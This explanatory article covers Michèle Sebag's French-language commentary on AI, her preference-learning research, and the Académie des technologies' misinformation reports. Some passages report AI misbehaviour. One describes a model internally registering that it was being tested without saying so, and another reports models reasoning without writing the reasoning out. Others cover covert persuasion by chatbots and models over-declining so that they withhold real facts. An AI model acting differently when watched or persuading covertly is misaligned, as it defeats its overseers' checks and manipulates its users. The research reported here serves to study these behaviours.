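# Michèle Sebag's French-language public commentary on AI's risks and effects on society

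## Who Michèle Sebag is and where she has spoken about AI

Michèle Sebag is a French computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. She is a research director at the CNRS, the French national research centre, and a member of the Académie des technologies ("the Academy"), a learned body that advises government and the public on technology. Most of her published work is technical and in English, but in French she has given some public talks, appeared in filmed hearings, and contributed to the Academy's reports. In July 2024 she spoke at the Academy about whose values makers build into chatbots such as ChatGPT, why chatbots invent facts, and why nobody can trace the biases they pick up in training.

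### Career

Sebag studied mathematics at the École normale supérieure in Sèvres and passed the *agrégation*, the competitive examination for teaching posts, in 1980. The same year she became an engineer at Thomson-CSF, the electronics group now called Thales. She started to learn about computer science and AI there, according to the short biography in *Some invited talks and tutorials* from LRI, Université Paris-Sud's computer science laboratory at Orsay. The dates come from Sebag's *Curriculum Vitae* (2014). She stayed at Thomson-CSF until 1985, earning a master's degree in economics during that time, then spent two years as a consulting engineer in machine learning and optimisation. Her 1990 doctorate at Université Paris-Dauphine was on learning from examples and rules together.

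She joined the CNRS in 1991 and worked for ten years in a mechanics laboratory at the École polytechnique. In 2001 she took over the machine-learning group at LRI, and in 2003 she and the computer scientist Marc Schoenauer founded TAO, a team shared with Inria, the French institute for computing research. The team later became TAU, for "Tackling the Underspecified", and SCAI, the AI centre of Sorbonne University, describes the two as its joint leaders. Sebag was also president of the French Association for AI from 2003 to 2010. SCAI dates her membership of the Academy from 2017, but her laboratory's notice of the election, LRI's *Michèle Sebag was elected member of the French Academy of technology* (2018), is dated 13 April 2018.

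The LRI biography lists applications of machine learning to the social sciences among Sebag's interests. She has given an invited talk on quality of life at work and economic performance, and has worked on matching job-seekers with vacancies.

### How a chatbot learns to answer

A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text plausibly; ChatGPT runs on one. The data scientist Éric Biernat described the training at the Academy's session of July 2024, whose edited transcript is Curien (2024), *IA générative et mésinformation*. The program receives text in pieces of about ten words, with the tenth hidden, and has to predict the missing word. Present systems take in far longer passages, but the exercise is much the same. With enough repetition, the program learns word order, then the fact that cats sleep and tables do not, then idiom and even irony. A person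 reading eight hours a day would need 150,000 years to get through as much text. The exercise rewards a likely next word, whether or not the resulting sentence is true, so Biernat concluded that a model trained in Galileo's day would answer that the sun goes round the earth.

At this stage a model can talk but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data to change how it answers. They often combine this with preference learning, which trains a system on people's judgements of which of two results is better. Preference learning suits goals that people can recognise but cannot define. Sebag (2015) gave the example of coffee in *Programmation*, slides for a talk to two French associations. No formula computes good taste, so an algorithm proposes recipes (33% arabica, 25% robusta and so on) and a taster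 says which cup is better. The algorithm builds a model of the taster's preferences from the answers and uses it to choose the next recipes. The hard part is to ask as few questions as possible.

OpenAI put the two techniques together in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

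- The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts.
- The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
- The team adjusted the language model so that its answers scored as high as possible with the reward model.

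The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often on tasks where the answer had to stay within a supplied text, though it still did so in 21% of cases. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers, and they did not equate these preferences with human values at large. Part of Sebag's 2024 talk depends on this difference.

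A model of this kind remains a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but can't easily tell how it gets from one to the other. Explainability is how well people can find out why a system gave a particular result. Sebag raised the matter years before ChatGPT. Her 2015 slides sum up deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, with the words "It works", followed by "But why?" and "Intelligibility?" Earlier in the same talk, she had described the older, logic-based kind of machine learning as intelligible. She valued intelligibility both as a means, because it helps with debugging, and as an end, "to keep the expert involved". She continued to study the question. ML Anthology's *Sebag, Michele*, a bibliography of 49 publications, includes a 2024 paper, *Cutting the Black Box*, on interpreting a deep neural network through concepts.

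### Her research on learning from preferences

Sebag worked on preference learning between 2011 and 2014 with Schoenauer and Riad Akrour, a doctoral student she and Schoenauer supervised together. In *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) gives his thesis topic as preference-based reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward is a number that a designer assigns to each situation. The team was motivated by swarm robotics, where the designer wants a certain behaviour from the whole swarm but doesn't know what reward to give a single robot or how to demonstrate what it should do. An expert can still watch two attempts and say which was better.

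In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) used that ability in a repeated process. The robot demonstrates a behaviour, and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. The program estimates what the expert values from the rankings, and the robot uses the estimate to construct its next attempt. They tried the method on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots.

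In the next paper, *APRIL* (2012), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag aimed to take up less of the expert's time. Their method represents each demonstration as a list of numbers **u**, the share of time the robot spent in each situation that its sensors and motors can distinguish. The expert's satisfaction is then a weighted sum, *J*(**u**) = **w** · **u**, with unknown weights **w**. Every ranking rules out some of the possible weights. For each candidate demonstration, the program takes the higher of the candidate's value and the best previous demonstration's value under each set of weights not yet ruled out, and averages the results. It chooses the candidate with the highest average. The exact average is impractical to compute, so the algorithm approximates it. A candidate scores poorly if it would give the program no new information or has no chance of beating the current best.

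Akrour and colleagues tested this on two standard problems, getting a car up a mountain and choosing drug doses in a simulated cancer treatment. In both, APRIL needed about 15 rankings to match a rival method that started with an expert's demonstration. No person ranked anything in these tests. In the cancer problem, a fixed rule replaced the expert and preferred whichever treatment left the smallest sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months. The paper's figure of "a couple of dozen rankings" therefore holds for a judge who applies a single criterion without error.

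People make mistakes when comparing options, especially when two are nearly equal. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014), which Sebag also co-wrote, allows for this. In its model, *z* is the true difference in value between two demonstrations and δ is the size of the user's zone of uncertainty. If the difference is larger than δ in either direction, the user ranks the pair correctly. Inside the zone, the user prefers the first with probability (δ + *z*) / 2δ, or one half when the two are equally good. The program is not given δ and lets it vary from one judgement to the next, since users tire or change their minds. With this model it solved some benchmark problems in a handful of interactions, and the team also used it to program Nao, a small humanoid robot. Akrour and colleagues conceded that the program cannot distinguish a user whose preferences serve her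 goal from one whose preferences are merely consistent, a limit that no noise model removes. Sebag had already presented work with Akrour and Schoenauer, titled *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, in Reykjavik in September 2013 (Sebag, 2013).

Christiano, Leike and colleagues wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as the 2012 and 2014 papers. They scaled it up to Atari games and more complex simulated robots. Ouyang and colleagues then applied this method to language models, so the work of Sebag's team is one of several origins of the way companies train chatbots.

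Scaling up required changes to the method as well as larger computers. Akrour's experts had to judge whole demonstrations, while Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one or two seconds and gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. They also replaced the weighted sum with neural networks, which could learn from a video game's screen without anyone first listing the features that matter.

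### The public record in French

The main items in which Sebag comments on AI, or contributes to such comment, are these. Other interviews and broadcasts may well exist.

| Date | Item | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | *Programmation*, talk to two French associations | Slides, French title, mostly English text |
| February 2018 | Portrait in the industry magazine *L'Usine nouvelle* | Press profile |
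| 2021 | Synthesis of the LINX conference at the École polytechnique | Filmed talk |
| Undated | Two hearings for the TESaCo project | Filmed hearings |
| 10 July 2024 | Talk at the Academy on what AI should not say | Edited transcript |
| December 2024 | Academy report | Collective report |
| June 2026 | Academy report | Collective report |

*L'Usine nouvelle* titled its profile of Sebag "Chercheuse tout-terrain", roughly "all-terrain researcher", and introduced her as head of the machine-learning and optimisation team. In a profile, the journalist chooses the topics and quotations, so only the quoted words count as the subject's own. An undated article for students and teachers on Éduscol, a French education ministry site, also includes a short profile of her.

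François Levin and Étienne Ollion organised the 2021 conference on what escapes artificial intelligence, and Sebag has supervised a doctoral student with Ollion. École Polytechnique's *A look back at the symposium "What escapes artificial intelligence?"* (2021) describes two days of discussion among philosophers, social scientists, physicists, musicologists and artists about whether there are limits to what AI can grasp. They discussed the little-seen human labour behind algorithms, machine translation, and what it means to "understand" something. A practising AI scientist led a discussion at the end of each day. École Polytechnique does not name these scientists, but SCAI credits Sebag with contributing to the conference and summing it up. Much of a conference summary reports what others argued, so a claim in hers is her own view only where she endorses it.

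TESaCo, "Emerging Technologies and Collective Wisdom", is a project of another learned body, the Academy of Moral and Political Sciences, and is directed by the philosopher Daniel Andler. It filmed Sebag's hearing in two parts, titled *Grands modèles de langage* (large language models) and *Apprentissage de modèles internes* (learning internal models). In machine learning, an internal model is usually a representation that a system forms of its surroundings and uses to predict what will happen next. The recordings are strong evidence of what Sebag said, but the titles alone establish only the subjects she was heard on, not her opinions.

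The transcript of the 2024 talk is good evidence of Sebag's views, because each speaker validated the transcript of their own part. But the document credits its writing to Élisabeth Bourguinat and Nicolas Curien, the economist who introduced the session, so some of the phrasing may be theirs. Nothing in the closing debate can be attributed to Sebag, because the transcript doesn't name the people who asked or answered questions. The Academy also states that the transcript does not represent its position.

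The two Academy reports pose the opposite difficulty, because they present the institution's position rather than any individual's. Curien told the July session that his working group on generative AI and misinformation had met about a dozen times, had heard some fifteen experts and was still drafting its recommendations. A text produced this way can show that Sebag took part and what the group agreed to publish, but not which sentences she wrote or whether she argued against some of them.

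## Her 2024 talk on teaching AI what not to say

Sebag gave her talk, "Apprendre à l'IA ce qu'il ne faut pas dire" (teaching AI what it must not say), at the Academy on 10 July 2024, directly after Biernat had explained how a language model learns. It fills a little over a page of Curien's transcript. She compared generative AI to a three-stage rocket. The system learns first to speak, then to converse, and then what not to say. Most of the talk was about the third stage and the people who shape it.

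### A superego for chatbots

Sebag called the third stage a layer of "surmoi" (superego), Freud's term for the part of the mind that holds a person's internalised prohibitions. This layer makes a chatbot refuse to answer questions such as how to kill one's wife. Her second stage corresponds roughly to fine-tuning on written examples in the InstructGPT procedure, and her third to preference learning, in which raters judge which answers are admissible. The section on language models in the Academy's December 2024 report, published as *IA générative & mésinformation* (2025), follows her talk closely.

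Earlier systems had no such layer, she said. She gave the examples of Siri and Cortana, the voice assistants of Apple and Microsoft, which she said became toxic or racist when toxic or racist users questioned them. The documented case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Ingram (2016) reported in *Fortune* that Tay was soon posting racist and sexist messages, including a denial of the Holocaust. The Academy's report cites Tay instead of the two assistants at the same point in the argument, so Sebag probably had Tay in mind.

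### Whose values

Sebag said that the choice of values for this layer depends heavily on the designers' culture. In her view, chatbots mostly reflect "Anglo-Saxon" culture (the usual French term for the English-speaking world), and having chatbots closer to French culture is a matter of sovereignty. According to the Académie des technologies, the raters' judgements align the model with the morals of the company that builds or commissions it.

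In an experiment reported in *Measuring the Machine* (2026), GPT-3 received an extract from a government document supporting *laïcité*, France's constitutional principle of secularism, and produced 12 texts in response. Only one kept the French meaning, in which the principle unites the nation and protects liberty. Others turned it into a dispute about Islam and national decline, which *Measuring the Machine* traces to American debates in the training data. OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, so this slant was probably present before any rater had judged an answer, and the designers' culture is only part of the explanation.

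Newer models also lean towards Western values. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked twelve models from American, French, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers ten questions from international values surveys. They placed the answers on a widely used map of national cultures, where one axis runs from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. Two models refused some questions and so had no position on the map. The other ten fell in the self-expression half, where Western countries cluster.

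Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral, had the same self-expression score as OpenAI's GPT-4o, 3.66, but scored as more traditional. Three Chinese Qwen models were also in the self-expressive half. On this evidence, building a chatbot in France does not by itself give it French values.

The exact positions are much less certain than the general lean. Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much a model's answer varied when they repeated a question and when they reworded the instructions, then compared this noise with the spread between models. The noise was larger in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%). When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its original one in 25 of 29 rewordings. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, which is as far apart as some countries are. With errors this large, the map cannot be used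 to tell whether a particular chatbot is closer to France or to the United States. All the questions were in English and Mistral-7B is a small model, so a larger one answering in French might give different results.

Users can correct some of the models' Western lean by naming a country in the prompt. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study of five GPT models, in which doing so brought later versions closer to that country's survey answers in 71–81% of cases but did not eliminate the Western default.

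"Anglo-Saxon" may also be too broad a label. In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (2025), Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel found that ChatGPT's values differ even from those of the average American. According to *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a 2023 comparison with opinion polls found that models trained on human feedback lean towards the views of liberal, well-paid and well-educated Americans.

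### When raters disagree

Sebag's next concern was that the people who train the system interpret their instructions through their own culture and points of reference. She gave the example of burning a flag at a demonstration, which raters judge as good or bad depending on their convictions. The Academy's working group found the raters' task so complex that the instructions are extremely hard to write, so making them more detailed is not an easy remedy.

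Even raters who follow their instructions perfectly can disagree, and the usual mathematics of preference learning then favours the majority. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about flag burning, and 60 of them prefer answer A to answer B. A standard preference model gives the answers scores *a* and *b*, and assumes that a rater prefers A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)).

For this to equal 0.6, A's lead *a* − *b* has to be ln(60/40), or about 0.41. A chatbot that always picks the higher score will always give answer A, so its output never reflects the view of the other 40 raters. It would do the same if only 51 raters had preferred A, though the lead would then be just 0.04.

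The score also doesn't show who disagreed with whom. A's lead is 0.41 if every rater leans slightly towards A, but also if 60 American raters all choose A and 40 French raters all choose B, the kind of cultural split that worried Sebag.

Developers often penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. If the model was at first equally likely to give either answer, and the penalty has strength β, the best balance between score and penalty is to give A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.41/β)). With β = 1 this is 60%, the same as the raters' own split. With β = 0.1 it is 98%. How often the model gives the minority answer therefore depends partly on the β that the developer chooses.

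### Tracing a bias in a black box

Sebag said that these biases are numerous and that nobody can trace them because deep learning works as a black box. She considered it vital to understand how AI constructs its answers, since AI is beginning to regulate essential parts of life such as health, justice and human resources.

Researchers can at least measure a model's bias from the outside. *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, from the French research institute CEA-List, describes one way to do this. The researchers took sentences about politics from the press and asked models whether each was positive, negative or neutral towards the politician it named. They then swapped in the names of more than 1,300 other politicians and left the rest of the sentence unchanged, so a systematic change in the answers pointed to a bias. Nearly 25 million predictions, from seven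 models in six languages, showed several clear trends. This kind of test can detect a bias but can't show how it got into the model.

Interpretability research looks for answers inside the model, whose internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn such a list into a written description and a second copy to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the more of the original information the description must contain.

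The team at the AI company Anthropic used the method to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. They found cases where the model's internal state indicated that it was being tested, although its answers did not mention this. Separately, AI agents with this tool investigated a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and could succeed even without access to its training data. The method's training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful description, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings on Claude with other methods.

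Two leading interpretability teams no longer make fully understanding neural networks their main goal. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, that Anthropic's team had moved away from this long-term aim and now gives priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it riskier to rely on what they write. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

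Cammarata is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most individual neurons, the small computing units of a network, even in models with trillions of parameters. Even if he is right, knowing what a neuron responds to does not show which rater or document produced a bias.

"Black box" is therefore a less accurate description than it was in 2024, although Sebag's point about tracing biases largely stands. The new tools also require access to a model's internal numbers, which a patient or defendant whose case depends on a company's private model will not normally have.

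### The world as it is

Developers train generative AI on a picture of the world with all its imperfections, and Sebag feared that using AI could make those imperfections permanent. The Academy's report gives a French example in which a model completes "Kevin came out of" with "prison" and "Jean-Benoît came out of" with "the house". In France, the name Kevin suggests a working-class background and Jean-Benoît a well-to-do one.

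More recent evidence partly supports her. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared survey data with 840 answers that GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini gave to ten personal dilemmas for ten countries. For Japan, the models reproduced traditional stereotypes that no longer match Japanese survey responses, which is the effect Sebag feared. Overall, however, the answers were more individualist than the survey data. The gap was by far the largest for Nigeria, so the models had not copied Nigerian society as it is. Models learn from what people have written about the world, and some societies have written far more than others.

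Sebag accepted that fine-tuning allows corrections, but called them superficial and their results debatable. As an example, she said that people considered ChatGPT too "woke" and too favourable to the Democrats, so someone retrained its upper layers on speeches by Donald Trump's vice-president. Overnight, she said, its answers began to present both human influence on the climate and Trump's defeat in the last election as open to debate.

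The story most likely comes from an experiment that Rozado (2023) described in *Danger in the Machine*, written for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. He gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, and 14 classified it as left-leaning. He then fine-tuned a related OpenAI model to lean right and named it RightWingGPT. He trained it on 354 answers to political test questions and 224 longer answers, which he selected by hand and based partly on conservative thinkers such as Milton Friedman and Roger Scruton. The computing cost less than $300. The model consistently preferred right-of-centre answers on tests he had kept out of the training.

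The two accounts differ in important ways. Rozado altered a separate model, not the ChatGPT that the public used, and his material did not consist of a vice-president's speeches. Such speeches would have been an odd choice for casting doubt on the election result, since Trump's only vice-president up to July 2024 was Mike Pence, who presided over the session of Congress that confirmed Trump's defeat. The Academy's report omits the story and includes only the more cautious statement that fine-tuning offers no absolute guarantee.

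Even so, other researchers have confirmed the general point. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024) describes a project that shifted models to the right with posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and to the left with political discussions from Reddit. A later case resembles the climate part of Sebag's story. In *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, *Scientific American* reported that Grok answered that climate change is a serious threat but that its immediacy "depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe". It is not clear from the answer whether retraining was the cause.

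ChatGPT has kept its earlier reputation. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) summarises a *Washington Post* test from the summer of 2026 in which ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini presented both left- and right-leaning ones.

RightWingGPT also bears on sovereignty. If a few hundred examples and $300 can change a model's politics, a French institution could adjust an existing model to its own values instead of building one from scratch. The institution would still depend on whoever controlled the original model.

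### Invented facts

Sebag said that language models work with probabilities and invent where they have none. She suggested asking ChatGPT for one's own biography, which produces a mixture of established facts and far-fetched guesses. Strictly speaking, a model always has probabilities for the next word. The Academy's report explains more exactly that as a text goes on, the training data contain fewer and fewer relevant examples, so the probabilities become less informative, but the model still selects words to form a plausible sentence.

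*PhantomBench* (2026) tests this by asking models about things that do not exist. Six mostly small models made up a meaning 33.4% of the time when asked what a non-existent term meant, but were wrong 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Asking a question that assumes the thing exists evidently encourages models to invent an answer.

Rates of invention vary widely between models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares how often models give a wrong answer with how often they decline to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 almost never declined, and its rate was 98–99%. The small versions of GPT-5 had a rate of 3–4%, and Anthropic's Claude models averaged 11%. Small models do not know more than large ones, so the improvement must come mainly from training them to decline. Invention is therefore less inevitable than Sebag's explanation implies, because a model can learn to decline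 when it lacks a fact.

That training has a drawback. Some newer models in the comparison appeared to know less than their predecessors, probably because they withheld facts they had learned. In *PhantomBench*, the models that most often declined to describe imaginary things also tended to decline more often to describe real ones.

Harder questions still produce high error rates. In *HalluScore* (2026), a set of Arabic questions chosen to provoke errors, Claude Sonnet gave false information in 36% of cases and OpenAI's o3 in more than 80%. Questions built on a false premise misled every model.

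### Learning from users

Sebag was more optimistic about the effect of public use. She cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, for the view that the real breakthrough was letting anyone interact with ChatGPT. If it gives a stupid answer, the user rephrases the question, and the system keeps and uses the whole exchange. She said that testing a chatbot therefore makes it more reliable, and that nobody knows how far this loop will go. She also quoted Yves Caseau, a fellow Academy member, who compared the difference between ChatGPT 3 and ChatGPT 4 to that between ape and human.

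Her description combines two processes. During a conversation, a chatbot can take a correction into account because the user's earlier messages are part of the text it continues. Its parameters stay the same, so the next user does not benefit. Developers can also store conversations and use them to train a later version. This is consistent with the Academy's report, which notes that a model's training stops at a certain date and that the model may lack more recent information. Caseau likewise compared two versions, rather than one version before and after use.

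Tay was an exception. Ingram described it as an experiment in real-time machine learning, and its users made it worse within a day. Microsoft said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns".

Mass use has not made chatbots more reliable at everything. Programmers who ask for code sometimes receive the name of a software package that does not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) puts the share of invented names at between 3.6% and 5.0% for five recent models, based on about 40,000 outputs from each. The industry's average has improved since 2024, but the best model that year already had a rate of 3.6%. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes that OpenAI reports lower rates of invented facts in general for GPT-5 but does not claim to have solved the problem.

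Sebag added that users also find ways around a chatbot's safeguards, and that many such gaps remained open.

### Formal checking

Sebag finished with research on making language models more robust, for example by coupling them with formal mathematical or logical systems. The Academy's report mentions pairing a model with the calculation program Mathematica. A proof checker goes further. The model generates a proof, which may still contain invalid steps, and a separate program accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules.

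Developers can use the same method on software by proving that a program has a stated property. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what the company's models can do, lists among its work *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, so Anthropic is now researching the direction Sebag named.

A checker can only assess a claim stated in formal terms, and a proof covers only what that statement includes. For instance, a proof that a program never makes a memory error does not show that the program does what its users want. Nobody has stated in formal terms what makes a biography accurate, or whether it is wrong to burn a flag.

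## The Academy's reports on AI and misinformation

Sebag contributed to two Academy reports on false information. Nicolas Curien directed the first, published in December 2024, which concentrates on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) and names her among six contributors. He and Thierry Weil directed the second, from June 2026, which covers false and manipulative information in any medium. The lawyer Winston Maxwell and the psychiatrist Serge Tisseron also contributed to the second report.

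*La lutte contre les informations toxiques à l'ère numérique* (2024), by Weil, Curien and colleagues, credits Tisseron with most of the pages on why people believe falsehoods. It credits none of its analysis or proposals to Sebag, including the chapters on the threats and on possible countermeasures.

### From poor information to deep fakes

In 2024 the Académie des technologies sorted bad information into categories that fit inside one another like Russian dolls:

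- Malinformation, or poor information, is the widest category. It includes anything incomplete, truncated or partisan, even if nothing in it is strictly wrong.
- Misinformation is the part of this that is false, whatever the reason.
- Disinformation is misinformation that someone has falsified on purpose to manipulate people.
- A deep fake is disinformation that someone has made with AI.

In 1938, for example, American newspapers wrongly claimed that Orson Welles's radio play about a Martian invasion had caused panic and suicides. According to the working group, the newspapers wanted to discredit radio, a new competitor. Their stories belong to all of the first three categories.

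Weil and colleagues replaced this scheme with two questions from the Council of Europe, which ask whether the information is false and whether someone intends to manipulate people with it. Misinformation now means only honest error, disinformation is false and manipulative, and malinformation is true but selective and manipulative. A deliberate lie therefore counts as misinformation in the first report but not in the second.

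Intent is difficult to prove, so Weil and colleagues suggested looking at what the sender gains, such as money or votes. They also adopted the broader term "toxic" for information that, whatever the intent behind it, makes people less able to understand their surroundings and to act in their own interest or the general interest. This covers an honest mistake about a vaccine as well as a propaganda campaign. But people disagree about what the general interest is. The group accepted that it is hard to fight selective argument without endangering free speech, since every lawyer picks the facts that help a client. It left malinformation largely outside its legal proposals.

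### The 2024 diagnosis

The Académie des technologies regarded false information as an old problem that digital technology has made worse. John Milton and John Stuart Mill expected true ideas to win in free competition with false ones, but the working group objected that the competition online is unequal. A true message appears once and surprises nobody, while anyone can copy a false one endlessly at almost no cost. Refuting a false message takes about ten times as much effort as inventing it. Platforms make their money from advertising, so they profit from whatever holds people's attention, true or not.

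Generative AI makes fakes more convincing and cheaper to produce. It can also run networks of chatbots that pass for people. The group cited a study of 1,140 X accounts that behaved alike, replied to one another and promoted suspicious websites. Before the 2024 elections, the European Digital Media Observatory considered fake audio the greatest risk because it is the hardest to recognise.

The group wrote that a massive invasion of falsehoods had not been established, and that the feared disruption of the 2024 elections had not happened. It thought it was too early to say whether better fakes would set off a wave of new demand or whether demand had already reached its limit.

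AI can also help detect fakes, but the tools lag behind. Detectors work well on long texts and badly on short posts, and developers have trained most of them only on English. The group blamed a lack of funding more than the technology. Companies invest billions in language models, while European governments struggle to find a few tens of millions for detection.

### Evidence on effects

The diagnosis is weakest on how false information affects people. Joëlle Toledano, an economist who also contributed to the report that year, told the Academy in a July 2024 session that 97% of the studies in one review covered only immediate online reactions. Those studies could not show whether anyone later voted differently or refused a vaccine.

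Exposure also appears to be low. In a French study cited by the Académie des technologies, participants spent 5% of their online news time on unreliable sources, or 0.16% of their total time online. The working group's conversion of this to five minutes a day cannot be right, because even 0.16% of 24 hours is just over two minutes. Five minutes is probably the time spent on all online news, in which case unreliable sources took up about 15 seconds. Exposure varied widely between participants. The 39% who visited such sources spent 11% of their news time on them.

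The group replied that small causes can have large effects, and that disinformation might be close to a threshold beyond which it would spread explosively. This is possible, but the group had no data showing such a threshold.

It also criticised a 2023 experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, who cut the share of like-minded posts in Facebook users' feeds by about a third for three months and found no effect on their convictions. About half of the posts initially agreed with the users, so perhaps too many remained for the cut to make a difference. The experiment also ran across an election, and people rarely reconsider a vote they have just cast. The researchers could have missed an effect for these reasons, but the objections don't show that there was one.

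The 2026 report includes the more alarming case of Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate for the Romanian presidency. He had about 1% support in early November 2024 and won 22.94% in the first round on 24 November. Tens of thousands of coordinated accounts had promoted him, mainly on TikTok, and influencers with about eight million followers in total had posted about the election. Romania's constitutional court annulled the vote. The case shows that a large covert campaign took place, but not how many votes it won. Weil and colleagues wrote that it is uncertain how toxic information alters beliefs, and even less certain how it alters behaviour. They suspected that the main damage is general distrust and confusion, not any particular false belief.

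Two experiments from 2026 supply some of the missing evidence, at least on AI. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving money is an action, so the donation result goes beyond the immediate reactions that Toledano complained about.

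Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a slower, more secretive method on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). A chatbot covertly argued against the users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinions by 21 points.

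In 2024 the Academy warned of chatbots that lie dormant and win people's trust before manipulating them. The eight-week result gives little support to this fear, though it concerns a single policy, and users who seldom raised the topic would have seen few of the arguments. Open persuasion appears to be more effective. Neither result shows that falsehoods persuade better than facts, and chatbots can also persuade people to give up false beliefs. The Academy cited a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% for at least two months.

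### The six proposals of 2024

The first proposal was ChatPedia, a chatbot that teachers and pupils would use and improve together, as volunteers do with Wikipedia. The Académie des technologies had noticed that pupils saw AI tools as assistants that "know everything" but could not get the help they wanted from them. It considered a ban on AI for homework pointless, because pupils would use it anyway. Pupils aged about 15 and over would keep their usual lessons and add an exercise with an open-source model in French. Groups would question the model in their own ways, then the whole class would criticise its answers. Pupils would learn to tell true answers from merely plausible ones, and they would be criticising the machine rather than the teacher.

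The proposal assumes that every conversation improves the model unless it introduces bias. Sebag expressed a similar hope in her talk. The classroom exercise would work without retraining, but the shared chatbot would need a permanent team to retrain it.

The proposed observatory of artificial publishing addresses another of her themes, the values built into chatbots. The group compared these values to a newspaper's editorial line, except that readers usually know the newspaper's. The observatory would ask the most popular models standard questions about gender, ethnicity, religion and political controversies, and publish the results every year. It would have to ask each question many times and in different words to allow for the noise that Nguyen and Ahmad measured.

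The artificiality score would apply to posts on very large platforms once they had spread beyond a set threshold. It would consist of the probability that a machine made the content and the probability that networks of fake accounts spread it. The publisher could contest the score, and a judge could use it as one piece of evidence of bad faith.

The Académie des technologies told the press, in *Lutte contre la mésinformation à l'ère de l'IA* (2025), that its proposed score would inform people about the origin and truthfulness of content. As the report defines it, the score cannot show whether content is true, because a real photograph with a false caption could score zero and an accurate diagram drawn by AI could score close to 100%.

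Detection errors are another difficulty. If 50 of 1,000 viral posts are synthetic, a detector that recognises 90% of them but also flags 10% of the authentic ones would flag 45 synthetic posts and 95 authentic ones. About two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong. The part of the score about fake accounts may be more useful, because platforms already look for coordinated behaviour and can act on it without deciding what is true.

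The other three proposals concern research, the media and criminal law:

- Insee, the French statistics office, and Inria would collect data on online activity together with data on votes, vaccination and assaults, so that researchers could look for causal links.
- An advisory committee attached to Arcom, the French media regulator, would promote good practice in science reporting. It would draw on the nearly one thousand members of the national academies.
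- Parliament would create an offence of spreading disinformation for a foreign power, with up to seven years in prison and a fine of €100,000. The false claims would have to be manifest, and their spread deliberate, massive and artificial or automated.

### What European and French law requires

French law does not forbid false statements as such. Under the 1881 press law, a court can fine someone for false news only if the person acted in bad faith and the news disturbed the peace or could have. A 2018 law also lets judges act quickly before elections against misleading claims spread deliberately, massively and by artificial or automated means.

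The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including disinformation, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can penalise those that do too little. The artificiality score depends directly on this law, because the Académie des technologies wanted the Commission to impose it as one of these steps. The statistical project depends on the law for access to platforms' data. ChatPedia, the observatory and the advisory committee could go ahead without the law, and the new offence is a matter for French criminal law.

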